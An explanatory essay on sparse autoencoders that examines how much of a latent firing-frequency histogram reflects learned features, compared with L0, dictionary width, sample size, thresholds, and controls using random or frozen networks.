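# Random, untrained and synthetic controls for the firing frequencies of sparse autoencoder latents

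## What does a firing-frequency histogram show, and why does it need a control?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to try to break that activity into parts a person can understand. Each part is a latent, a hidden unit of the autoencoder that outputs zero on most of the text and a positive number on the rest. A latent's firing frequency is the fraction of the text on which it is non-zero, and a frequency histogram shows how many latents have each frequency. Researchers use these histograms to judge whether an autoencoder has trained well. More ambitiously, they also use them as evidence of how many concepts the larger network holds and how rare those concepts are.

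But an autoencoder produces a histogram whatever data it receives. To find out how much of the histogram's shape comes from what the network learned, researchers need a control, or null model, which is a comparison run without that learning.

### Activations, superposition and the autoencoder

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers called the activation vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that vector has 4,096 entries. Most entries, or neurons, don't stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

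One likely cause is superposition. According to this hypothesis a network represents more features than its activation vector has dimensions, because each feature gets its own direction in the space of activations and not its own neuron. (A feature, throughout, is a property that the network actually represents, such as "this text is in Arabic". A latent is only the autoencoder's attempt at one.) Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

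$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \mathbf{f}_j$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is an activation vector with $n$ entries, $\mathbf{f}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, the number of features $m$ is much larger than $n$, and the coefficients $a_j$ are never negative and mostly zero.

It matters that features are mostly zero, because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more features than that, they interfere, and the interference does little harm only if features seldom occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks with two dimensions. When features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network fitted four of them into the same two dimensions, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions.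 The theory therefore depends on how often features occur, and a chart of those frequencies for a real model would be very useful.

The autoencoder tries to recover the decomposition from activations alone. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

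The vector $\mathbf{z}$ holds one number per latent, and the function $\sigma$ turns many of those numbers into exact zeros. Each column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ when it fires. The number of latents is the dictionary width, and it usually exceeds $n$ by a wide margin: Bricken and colleagues went from 512 latents to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons. Training minimises a loss with two terms,

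$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{z})$$

where the squared error rewards faithful reconstruction, $S$ is a penalty on using many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the trade between them. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token.

Sparse autoencoders set latents to zero in several ways, which differ in when a latent counts as firing. The original method uses an L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations, which gives a usable training signal but also shrinks every activation. TopK, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied to OpenAI's GPT-4, keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and zeroes the rest, so the experimenter sets L0 directly. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), applies that limit to a batch of tokens as a whole, so some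 tokens use a single latent and others more than 80. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalises L0 itself.

The usual score for reconstruction is explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]\|_2^2}$$

which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an autoencoder that does no better than always guessing the average activation. Definitions vary a little. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, a suite of 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, divide by the squared length of $\mathbf{x}$ without subtracting the average, which gives a more flattering number whenever the average is far from zero.

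### Building the histogram

To measure firing frequency, an experimenter runs $N$ tokens of text through the network and the autoencoder, counts the tokens on which latent $i$ is above zero, and divides by $N$. Some papers call the result density. Take five invented latents and a million tokens:

| Latent | Tokens on which it fires | Firing frequency | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200,000 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
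| B | 4,000 | 0.004 | −2.4 |
| C | 1,500 | 0.0015 | −2.8 |
| D | 30 | 0.00003 | −4.5 |
| E | 0 | 0 | none |

With one bar for each factor of ten, the histogram has one latent between 0.1 and 1, two between 0.001 and 0.01, and one between 0.00001 and 0.0001. Nearly everyone uses a logarithmic axis because B, C and D would be crowded together near zero on a linear one. Latent A is commonly called a dense latent because it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Latent E is a dead latent, meaning it never fires, and it doesn't appear on the chart because zero has no logarithm.

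The number of tokens sampled determines the lowest nonzero firing frequency a histogram can show. It also affects which latents count as inactive. He et al. class a latent as inactive if it doesn't fire for 100,000 tokens, while Gao et al. require 10 million. If a latent fires once per million tokens on average, and its firings are independent, the first test will class it as inactive about 90% of the time and the second almost never will.

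The count also ignores activation strength, so an activation barely above zero adds as much to a latent's frequency as a very strong one.

### From latents to features

Bricken and colleagues used the histogram as one of several signals of autoencoder quality, because they found no single number that tracked quality the way test loss does in ordinary machine learning. They trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer version of the transformer, the standard design for language models. In the histogram, they looked for a larger number of recovered features and a lower minimum frequency among them. They reasoned that a language model probably contains features across a wide range of frequencies, and that an autoencoder has trouble finding the rare ones because there are so few examples to train on.

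They called the histogram a "decent proxy" for their own impression of how good an autoencoder was and found it useful for quick iteration, though they acknowledged that the evidence for this was anecdotal. They also warned that there was much about the distribution they did not understand. Still, they used it to choose learning rates, by counting the "real" features each setting produced. When wider autoencoders turned up more latents and rarer ones, they took this to suggest that they had not yet found all of the transformer's features.

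The controls test that last step, which infers how often the network's features occur from how often the latents fire. The inference requires the latents' directions to match the features' directions, which Korznikov and colleagues call a fundamental premise of SAEs. Each latent must also fire when, and only when, its feature is present. Finally, the features must belong to the network, rather than being patterns in the text that any network would pass along.

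Even a good latent can fire at a different frequency from the concept it seems to represent. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to Arabic script, which they picked because it was easy to analyse. Only 81% of the tokens on which it fires are Arabic. In the random samples they inspected, it also misses the prefix "al-" (the definite article) five times, and a different latent fires in exactly those places. Its firing frequency is therefore not the frequency of Arabic text, though the two are presumably related.

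Researchers can also make this inference without stating it. For an experiment with artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues had to decide how often each true feature should occur. They spread the probabilities evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 3 in a million to about 6 in a hundred, to reflect the "long-tailed activations found in practice", citing a suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They therefore used the measured frequencies of latents as the template for the frequencies of features. This is a reasonable choice, since nobody has a list of a language model's true features, but it assumes that the two sets of frequencies are similar, which is part of what researchers want to find out.

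### What else could shape the histogram

The most obvious rival explanation for a histogram's shape is the autoencoder's own settings. He and colleagues compared SAEs of 32,000 and 128,000 latents and found that the wider ones had histograms shifted towards lower frequencies. They called this expected, and did not credit it to the discovery of rarer features, because they had fixed the number of active latents per token (L0) at 50 and the wider autoencoder had more latents to share them among. They do argue, from individual examples, that wider SAEs also find new features. Bricken and colleagues held the L1 coefficient constant instead of L0, so the same explanation doesn't carry over exactly, but the settings are clearly another possible cause of the leftward shift that they read as a sign of undiscovered features. The type of SAE matters too. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that TopK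 and JumpReLU autoencoders tend to have more latents firing on over 10% of tokens than an older design, the Gated SAE. These latents made up under 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000, but the network was the same in each case.

Training is another possible explanation. Gao et al. found that up to 90% of latents died if they took no precautions. With better initialization and an extra loss term, only 7% were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents. Bricken et al. attributed a cluster of extremely rare latents to the training process and not to the transformer. He et al. treat the histogram mainly as a check on training, and aim for about 10% inactive latents and fewer than 2% firing on more than a tenth of tokens. Some of the agreement between published histograms may therefore come from researchers tuning their autoencoders until the histograms look as expected.

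A latent's firing frequency also depends on the text used to measure it. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' training data. If the Arabic latent were measured on a corpus with ten times that proportion of Arabic, and responded to each kind of token as before, its frequency would rise about eightfold. That would move it most of the way to the next bar of the histogram, with no change to the network or the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses this dependence to find latents specific to one language, by comparing each latent's firing probability across corpora in different languages.

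The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is the network's architecture. Even an untrained transformer turns each token into a vector and mixes it with its neighbours according to a fixed design, which may be enough to give its activations some of the structure that an SAE picks up. Experiments on trained networks alone can't rule this out. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) took an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, deleted the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Deleting the subspace of an equally large set of ordinary latents had no such effect. This is convincing evidence for their conclusion that dense latents come from the activations and are not an accident of SAE training. But every activation came from a trained network, so the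 experiment doesn't show whether the dense subspace existed before the network was trained.

### Borrowing a test from image classifiers

Interpretability researchers had already met this kind of problem with image classifiers. A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image, meant to mark the pixels that mattered to a classifier's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the classifier has learned. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random values, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those from a network trained on the true labels.

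The plain gradient and GradCAM gave different maps once the weights were random, as they should. Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomized. They still looked sensible because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no training and no model. Even a plausible-looking map cannot be evidence of what the network learned if it stays the same when everything the network learned is removed.

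*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the distribution of the data, and that Guided Backpropagation passes when the task changes to one designed to control for confounding factors. Failing the test on one task therefore doesn't show that a method fails on every task. The result can depend on the setup, so a control for an SAE should match the real run in text, width and L0, and differ only in the factor being tested.

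In 2023, Bricken and colleagues included a transformer with randomised weights among their comparisons. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) cites Adebayo and colleagues and applies their check to SAEs across a family of language models. It adds a harsher control that replaces each token's vector with random noise, so the same token gets a different vector each time it appears. Korznikov and colleagues instead freeze the autoencoder's encoder or decoder at random values and train the rest. The remaining control is artificial data with planted frequencies, for which the experimenter knows the true frequencies.

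If a control produced the same histogram as the autoencoder being tested, the histogram's shape would not be evidence of learning. The trained network might still have features at the measured rates, since both histograms might follow the same regularities in the text. Experimenters have mostly scored their controls on other measures, though. Heap and colleagues mainly compare interpretability scores, reconstruction, and how many different tokens a latent responds to. Korznikov and colleagues mainly compare reconstruction, interpretability, and how useful latents are for detecting and editing concepts. Two autoencoders can tie on all of these and still have quite different histograms.

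## How much of the histogram is fixed before any feature is learned?

The average firing frequency of the latents equals L0 divided by the dictionary width, regardless of which network the activations came from or what the latents learn. The spread around that average can vary, but a wide spread can also arise without any learned features.

### The frequencies add up to L0

Suppose an experimenter runs $N$ tokens through an autoencoder with $M$ latents and fills in a table with one row per token and one column per latent, writing 1 where the latent fires and 0 where it doesn't. Each row contains L0 ones on average, so the table contains $N \times L_0$ ones. Column $i$ contains $N p_i$ ones, where $p_i$ is the firing frequency of latent $i$. Both are counts of the same ones, so

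$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i = L_0, \qquad \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i = \frac{L_0}{M}$$

The derivation uses no fact about the data. It holds for a trained network, an untrained one, or pure noise.

A TopK autoencoder with $k = 32$ and 262,144 latents on Pythia-6.9b, from the model family that Heap and colleagues study, has an average firing frequency of 32/262,144, or about $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$. This is one token in 8,192. An autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 has an average of 160/73,728, or about $2.2 \times 10^{-3}$, which is one token in 461. The second average is 18 times higher, so the two are more than one bar apart on a histogram with one bar per factor of ten. The gap would be the same if both autoencoders had trained on random numbers with the same L0s and latent counts.

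The identity also gives the size of the shift that He and colleagues saw when they widened their dictionary from 32,000 to 128,000 latents at a fixed L0 of 50. With four times as many latents, the average firing frequency falls to a quarter, which moves it 0.6 of the width of a histogram bar spanning a factor of ten.

A fixed L0 also limits the number of dense latents. If L0 is 50, fewer than 500 latents can fire on more than 10% of tokens, because 500 such latents would by themselves push L0 above 50. In a dictionary of 32,000, that is under 1.6%. An autoencoder of that width and L0 therefore always meets He and colleagues' target of fewer than 2% dense latents, even on noise.

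Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) compared a language model before and after further training in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. Their autoencoders are TopK with $k = 50$, so mean L0 is "uninformative by construction" and cannot show whether further training narrowed the model's activity to fewer latents. They also measured how unequal the firing frequencies are, which $k$ does not fix, and found that the result mostly reflected the base model rather than the further training.

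The identity fixes the ordinary average of the firing frequencies, but the histogram has a logarithmic axis, so its position also depends on how unequal the frequencies are. The average of the logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average, and it falls further below as the frequencies become more unequal. Suppose the histogram is a bell curve on the logarithmic axis. If its standard deviation is 0.5 in $\log_{10}$ units, the median latent fires about half as often as the average. If the standard deviation is 1, the median latent fires 14 times less often than the average. In the Gemma example, this increase in spread would move the peak from about $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ with no change in L0 or dictionary width.

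Dead latents, by contrast, raise the average firing frequency of the live ones. They count towards $M$ but add nothing to the sum, so if 90% of latents are dead, as Gao and colleagues found when they took no steps to prevent it, the average among live latents is ten times the average over all $M$.

The same rule applies to synthetic data. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, an average of 34 true features are active per sample, which follows from the firing probabilities the experimenters assigned. If an autoencoder has as many latents as there are true features, and the same L0 as the data, its average firing frequency will match that of the true features even if it has found none of them.

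### The left edge depends on the sample

On a sample of $N$ tokens, the lowest bar a histogram can have is at $1/N$. A latent with a true frequency of $p$ goes silent for the whole sample with probability

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

if its firings are independent. For a latent that fires once per 100 million tokens, that probability is 90% on a sample of 10 million tokens and 37% on 100 million. It only falls to 5% at about 300 million. On any smaller sample the experimenter can't reliably tell this latent from a dead one. Real firings tend to cluster in particular documents, so the true requirement is higher still.

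Inverting the formula gives an upper limit on a latent's frequency. If the latent never fires on $N$ tokens, its frequency is probably below $3/N$ (with 95% confidence). *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports latents that stayed dead across more than 250 million tokens. Their frequency is probably below about one in 80 million, which is low enough to treat them as dead for most purposes, though it isn't zero.

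A small sample can make a large share of a dictionary look dead. Chen and colleagues compute which latents fire together from 500 activation vectors. With 50 active latents each, those vectors contain 25,000 firings, so at least 7,768 of the dictionary's 32,768 latents (24%) never fire in the sample. This need not hurt their analysis, which keeps only the strongest pairs, but a histogram from the same sample would show a large "dead" group caused only by the small sample size. The lowest nonzero frequency it could show would be 1 in 500, which is above the dictionary's average firing frequency.

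Sampling noise also spreads out the measured frequencies just above the floor. If many latents all have a true frequency of one in a million and are measured on a million tokens, about 37% will not fire, 37% will fire once, 18% twice and 6% three times. The histogram will show most of the latents that fire spread over a factor of three, even though their true frequencies are the same.

### Bell curves and thresholds

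The floor explains only the left edge. Much wider histograms come from the way a latent decides to fire. An encoder multiplies the activation vector by the latent's encoder vector, which gives one number, the projection, and the latent fires if that number exceeds a threshold. When the input is Gaussian noise, the projection follows a bell curve. On real activations it often does so roughly, because it adds up thousands of small contributions. If latent $i$ has threshold $\theta_i$ (with the encoder's bias included) and its projection has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, then

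$$p_i = Q\!\left(\frac{\theta_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds $t$. This probability falls extremely fast:

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the mean | Firing frequency | One token in |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | 740 |
| 4 | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 32,000 |
| 5 | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3.5 million |

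Moving the threshold from 3 to 5 standard deviations lowers the frequency by a factor of about 4,700. A dictionary whose thresholds span that range has a histogram more than three and a half orders of magnitude wide, even if none of its latents corresponds to a feature. Near a threshold of 4, two latents whose thresholds differ by half a standard deviation land nearly a full bar apart. The Gemma and Pythia averages from earlier correspond to thresholds of about 2.9 and 3.7 standard deviations, so ordinary autoencoders operate in the range where frequency depends strongly on the threshold.

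Some evidence suggests that trained latents have such bell curves. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), also by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, plots how strongly the training inputs project onto the decoder vectors of BatchTopK autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 10 or 2,000, the plot shows a wide bell curve centred on zero, which they take as a sign that latents are mixing correlated features. The curve is much narrower at 200 and narrower still at 750, where it also has a large hump at projections above 10. A bell-curve null can't reproduce this hump, which suggests that some latents respond strongly to something distinct. But the plots pool all the latents, so they don't show how often any single latent fires.

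The same paper points out that different latents may need different thresholds, though BatchTopK, unlike JumpReLU, can't adjust them separately. Latents with a shared threshold can still fire at different frequencies because $\sigma_i$ differs between them.

### TopK on two kinds of noise

A thought experiment with a random dictionary shows how much $\sigma_i$ matters. Each latent has a random, untrained encoder vector of length 1, the input is noise, and the encoder keeps only the $k$ largest projections on each token.

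Isotropic noise has the same variance in every direction, so every projection has the same standard deviation. The cutoff for entering the top $k$ is also nearly the same for every latent, so each fires at a rate close to $k/M$. Small differences remain because some random vectors happen to have closer neighbours than others to compete with. With the Pythia settings and a sample of 10 million tokens, each latent fires about 1,220 times, with random variation of about 3%, so the histogram is one narrow spike.

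If the noise has unequal variances, latents that point more towards the high-variance directions have projections that vary more. For example, if three latents have projections with standard deviations of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, a cutoff of 4 corresponds to 5.0, 4.0 and 3.3 standard deviations. The first latent fires on about 3 tokens in 10 million and the third on about 4 in 10,000, which is 1,500 times as often. A modest difference in variance therefore puts the three latents in different bars of the histogram.

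Random latents differ more in $\sigma_i$ when the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. If half of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B's activation vector share all the variance equally, the variance of a random latent's projection typically differs from the average by about 3%, and firing rates at the Gemma settings differ by only about 10%. If just 20 dimensions share the variance, the typical difference is about 30%, and firing rates differ several-fold.

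In the extreme case, one dimension carries all the variance. The same $k$ latents are then active on every token where that coordinate is positive, and another $k$ are active where it is negative. These $2k$ latents each fire on half the tokens and every other latent is dead, but the frequencies in the histogram still add up to $k$.

Random noise can produce histograms ranging from a single spike to a mixture of dense and dead latents, so isotropic noise is a weak control. If its histogram differs from the trained autoencoder's, the only reason may be that real activations have unequal variances. Noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations would be a better control.

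Real activations are not isotropic. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed an autoencoder's decoder to random directions on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, uniform directions gave an explained variance of 0.43, and directions drawn to match the covariance of the activations gave 0.57. The two procedures would have been the same if the activations had equal variance in every direction.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

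That result comes from a larger set of experiments in which Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and crippled the autoencoder. They trained on activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 and 131,072 latents respectively. They used 500 million tokens of web text, five values of L0 from 80 to 320, and several autoencoder types, including BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Data order and starting weights were the same across versions. They compared full training with three restricted versions:

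- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder vectors stay at their random starting values. The encoder can still learn when each latent should fire.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder vectors stay random. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

Besides explained variance, they scored each version on interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. For interpretability, one copy of a language model (GPT-4o-mini) describes a latent based on the passages that activate it most strongly, and a second copy uses the description to guess which of 100 other passages activate it. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best separates texts with and without a concept such as positive sentiment, then measures how well it classifies new texts, where chance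 is 0.5. Causal editing swaps latent values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks whether this changes the country the model gives without changing other facts.

The headline comparison is close. The frozen versions score 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for full training, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. On explained variance, the soft-frozen JumpReLU autoencoder reaches 0.79 against 0.85. But these figures take the best restricted version on each measure. For BatchTopK at layer 12 and an L0 of 160, the separate results are:

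| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No restricted version keeps up with the fully trained autoencoder on all three measures: reconstruction, editing and probing. The soft-frozen decoder does well on reconstruction and editing but scores 0.06 lower on probing, while the frozen decoder does well only on probing. The frozen encoder, whose latents respond to random directions, is behind on all three. Its latents are also much less interpretable than the headline result suggests, with only about 30% scoring above 0.7.

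The soft-frozen decoder is the most competitive version and also the least random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the allowed distance of any starting vector is below $10^{-315}$, and conclude that the decoder is very unlikely to align with real features. The calculation is right about full alignment, but the constraint still leaves a lot of room to learn. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, and training can point that component anywhere. Each latent can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with nearly any feature, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

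Tightening the limit to a minimum cosine of 0.95, which leaves a free component of about 0.31, lowered probing only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681. Explained variance fell more, from 0.785 to 0.691. So the scores don't depend heavily on this freedom, though the free component is still far larger than chance alignment.

The causal editing score averages two measures, whether the targeted fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing should fail the first and pass the second, so it should score near 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder JumpReLU autoencoder collapsed completely, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing score of 0.500. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained autoencoder. Similar editing scores on that model are therefore weak evidence about either autoencoder.

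The statistical tests also favour full training more than the headline result does. Over 30 comparisons with three random seeds each, full training was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. The remaining comparisons showed no significant difference, but with three seeds that is weak evidence that the two are equal.

### Nobody has plotted the frozen histograms

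Korznikov and colleagues publish no firing-frequency histogram for any of these autoencoders, in the main text or the appendices. The scores can't replace one. The interpretability test, for example, uses 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 that don't, whether the latent fires on one token in a hundred or one in a million.

Korznikov and colleagues count a latent as dead if its firing frequency is below one in a million. Of 73,728 latents, they find 0.1% dead (about 70) with full training, 0.5% (about 370) with a frozen decoder and 1% (about 740) with a frozen encoder. In a separate comparison on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, they select latents from both trained and random autoencoders that fire on less than 0.1% of inputs. The random autoencoders therefore contain rare latents, but the paper doesn't report how many.

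By the same identity, at an L0 of 160, the trained and frozen autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B must all have an average frequency of about $2.2 \times 10^{-3}$, and the dead latents change that by 1% at most. The spread around this average is still unknown. If the random projections in the frozen encoder are roughly normally distributed, 99% of its thresholds must lie below about 4.75 standard deviations, since a higher threshold would give a latent a firing frequency below one in a million. Within that limit, the histogram could still be either narrow or very wide.

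None of the three versions is a clean null for frequency. Training can still change how often each latent fires through the encoder when the decoder is frozen, and through the thresholds when the encoder is frozen. To isolate training's effect on the histogram, an experimenter would have to fix the encoder and give every latent the same threshold, chosen only to match the L0 of the trained autoencoder.

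### Replies and follow-ups

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) comes closest to a reply. It audits the benchmark suite that supplied the probing and editing scores. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known, and checked whether the benchmark scores track how well the latents match those features. When Chanin probed with 16 latents for single features that autoencoders of their size should cover, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every trained autoencoder, but their average cosine similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two autoencoders can therefore get nearly the same probing score even though one has matched the features much better.

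Chanin also measured how much the benchmarks vary when only the random seed changes. For probing with one latent, two single-run scores on the same autoencoder had to differ by about 0.035 to be reliably different. In Korznikov and colleagues' layer 12 results, the gap between full training and the best frozen version is 0.029. Their figures average three runs, which reduces the noise, but their own fully trained scores vary by 0.026 between seeds. A tie on this measure may therefore occur because the benchmark is too imprecise to detect a difference, as easily as because the autoencoders learned nothing.

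Korznikov and colleagues have since narrowed their conclusion. In the February 2026 version of their abstract, they concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, they claim only that current metrics cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The narrower claim fits their data better.

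Other researchers have adopted the random dictionary as a routine control. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports every score for agreement between training runs against a random-dictionary baseline. Chen and colleagues found that further training changes which latents fire together, and when they repeated the test with a random dictionary, they detected the change there too. Random latents can therefore carry information about the network whose activations they receive, so a histogram from a random dictionary on a trained model is still influenced by that model. Removing this influence requires randomizing the network itself.

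## What do autoencoders find in networks with random weights?

Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of the autoencoder at random values but left the language model unchanged, so the activations still reflected everything the model had learned. The opposite control trains the whole autoencoder on a network with random weights. Any latents it finds must come from the text, the network's architecture or the autoencoder's training.

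Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on randomly weighted versions of a one-layer transformer, a family of larger language models, and models of chess and Othello. In the language models, the autoencoders found many latents that are easy to describe, and many of these respond to a single word or word fragment.

### Shuffling a one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues wanted to know whether their latents described the model or only the text. To test this, they randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their trained transformer. Shuffling keeps the same numbers in each matrix but changes their arrangement, and what the network has learned depends on that arrangement.

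With shuffled weights, the network can no longer predict text, but its activations still depend on which token it is reading. The researchers shuffled the weights once and then kept them fixed, so a given token still gets the same vector every time it appears. Attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens, still mixes earlier tokens into the current one, though not usefully.

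An autoencoder trained on these activations produced many single-token latents, for words such as "span", "file" and "nature" and for the full stop. Other latents fired on what looked like arbitrary subsets of recognisable contexts, such as computer code or LaTeX. Bricken and colleagues could not find sensible interpretations for these, and they published all the latents on a browsable page so readers could try. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

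The scores in their appendix don't fit that conclusion neatly. The median of the main automated score was higher for the shuffled network's latents than for the trained network's. To produce this score, the language model Claude read 49 snippets of text showing where a latent fires and wrote an explanation. In a fresh conversation, Claude used the explanation to predict the latent's activation on each of the 540 tokens in 60 other snippets. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and true activations.

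The appendix explains that the shuffled network's latents fall into two clusters. Bricken and colleagues call a latent "single token" if the same token has the largest activation in all 20 examples from its top activation range. The shuffled network had more of these latents than the trained one, and they were purer, firing on the same token even at their weakest activations. They scored very well because an explanation like "fires on the word *nature*" is easy to write and apply. The shuffled network's other latents scored about as badly as the model's individual neurons, and lower than the trained network's latents that were not single-token.

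A median does not show this kind of split. In an invented example, one dictionary has 60 latents that score 0.9 and 40 that score 0.1, and a second has 100 latents that all score 0.7. The first has the higher median (0.9 against 0.7) but the lower mean (0.58 against 0.7), so which dictionary looks more interpretable depends on whether the median or the mean is reported.

The other two tests favoured the trained network. One measured whether a latent's effect on the model's output fits its explanation. Given only the explanation and 100 tokens, Claude had to pick out the 50 that the latent makes more likely to come next. Median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained network's latents, 0.53 for its neurons and 0.5 (chance) for the shuffled network's latents. Bricken and colleagues call the last figure unsurprising. The autoencoder trains only on activations, not on how the rest of the network uses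 them. Any match between what triggers a latent and what it promotes therefore has to come from the network, and a shuffled network has nothing to produce one.

A human annotator also scored the trained network's latents higher, but partly for the same reason. Out of a maximum of 14 points, some of the shuffled network's latents scored zero, as polysemantic neurons typically do, and others did better but still scored below the trained network's. Three of the 14 points are for sensible effects on the output, which a network with random weights can't earn, so even a latent that fired perfectly consistently on a single token would score at most about 11. The human scores are therefore not a clean comparison of how well the two sets of latents describe the text.

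Heap and colleagues, who ran the larger experiment two years later, write that these automated scores distinguished the trained and random networks. The output test did, but the shuffled network scored higher than the trained one on the measure that most people mean by automated interpretability. Their own finding, that such scores fail to separate trained from random networks, therefore departs less from the 2023 result than they suggest.

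### Five versions of Pythia

A one-layer transformer is a weak test because it can build little that is abstract. Heap and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia is a set of open language models released with their weights from before training as well as after. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the vector has entries and kept 32 active per token. The autoencoders were trained on 100 million tokens of RedPajama, an open collection of web text. For Pythia-6.9B, they trained one autoencoder at every fourth layer, or eight per version of the network.

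They compared five versions of each network:

| Version | Token vectors | Other weights | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | Everything |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random, matched to the trained mean and variance | Learned similarities between words, and the scale of the weights |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | Random, matched to the trained mean and variance | Random, matched to the trained mean and variance | A fixed vector for each token, and the scale of the weights |
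| Step-0 | As at initialisation | As at initialisation | A fixed vector for each token |
| Noise control | Fresh random numbers at each occurrence | Learned | All the learned processing, with no text to process |

(An embedding is the vector a model assigns to a token before any layer acts on it.)

The version with random embeddings is closest to Bricken and colleagues' shuffle, but it preserves only the mean and variance of each weight matrix, while a shuffle keeps every individual weight. Any very large weights in the trained network would survive shuffling but be lost here. The version that keeps its embeddings is still partly trained. Words with related meanings probably still start with related vectors, and an autoencoder could pick up those relationships even though the layers above are random.

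Only the Step-0 network is actually untrained. In the noise control, the network has learned a great deal, but no latent can track words, so an explanation based on the text should do no better than chance. Heap and colleagues expected this result, and the control mainly shows that the scoring method doesn't give high scores to explanations of latents that don't track the text.

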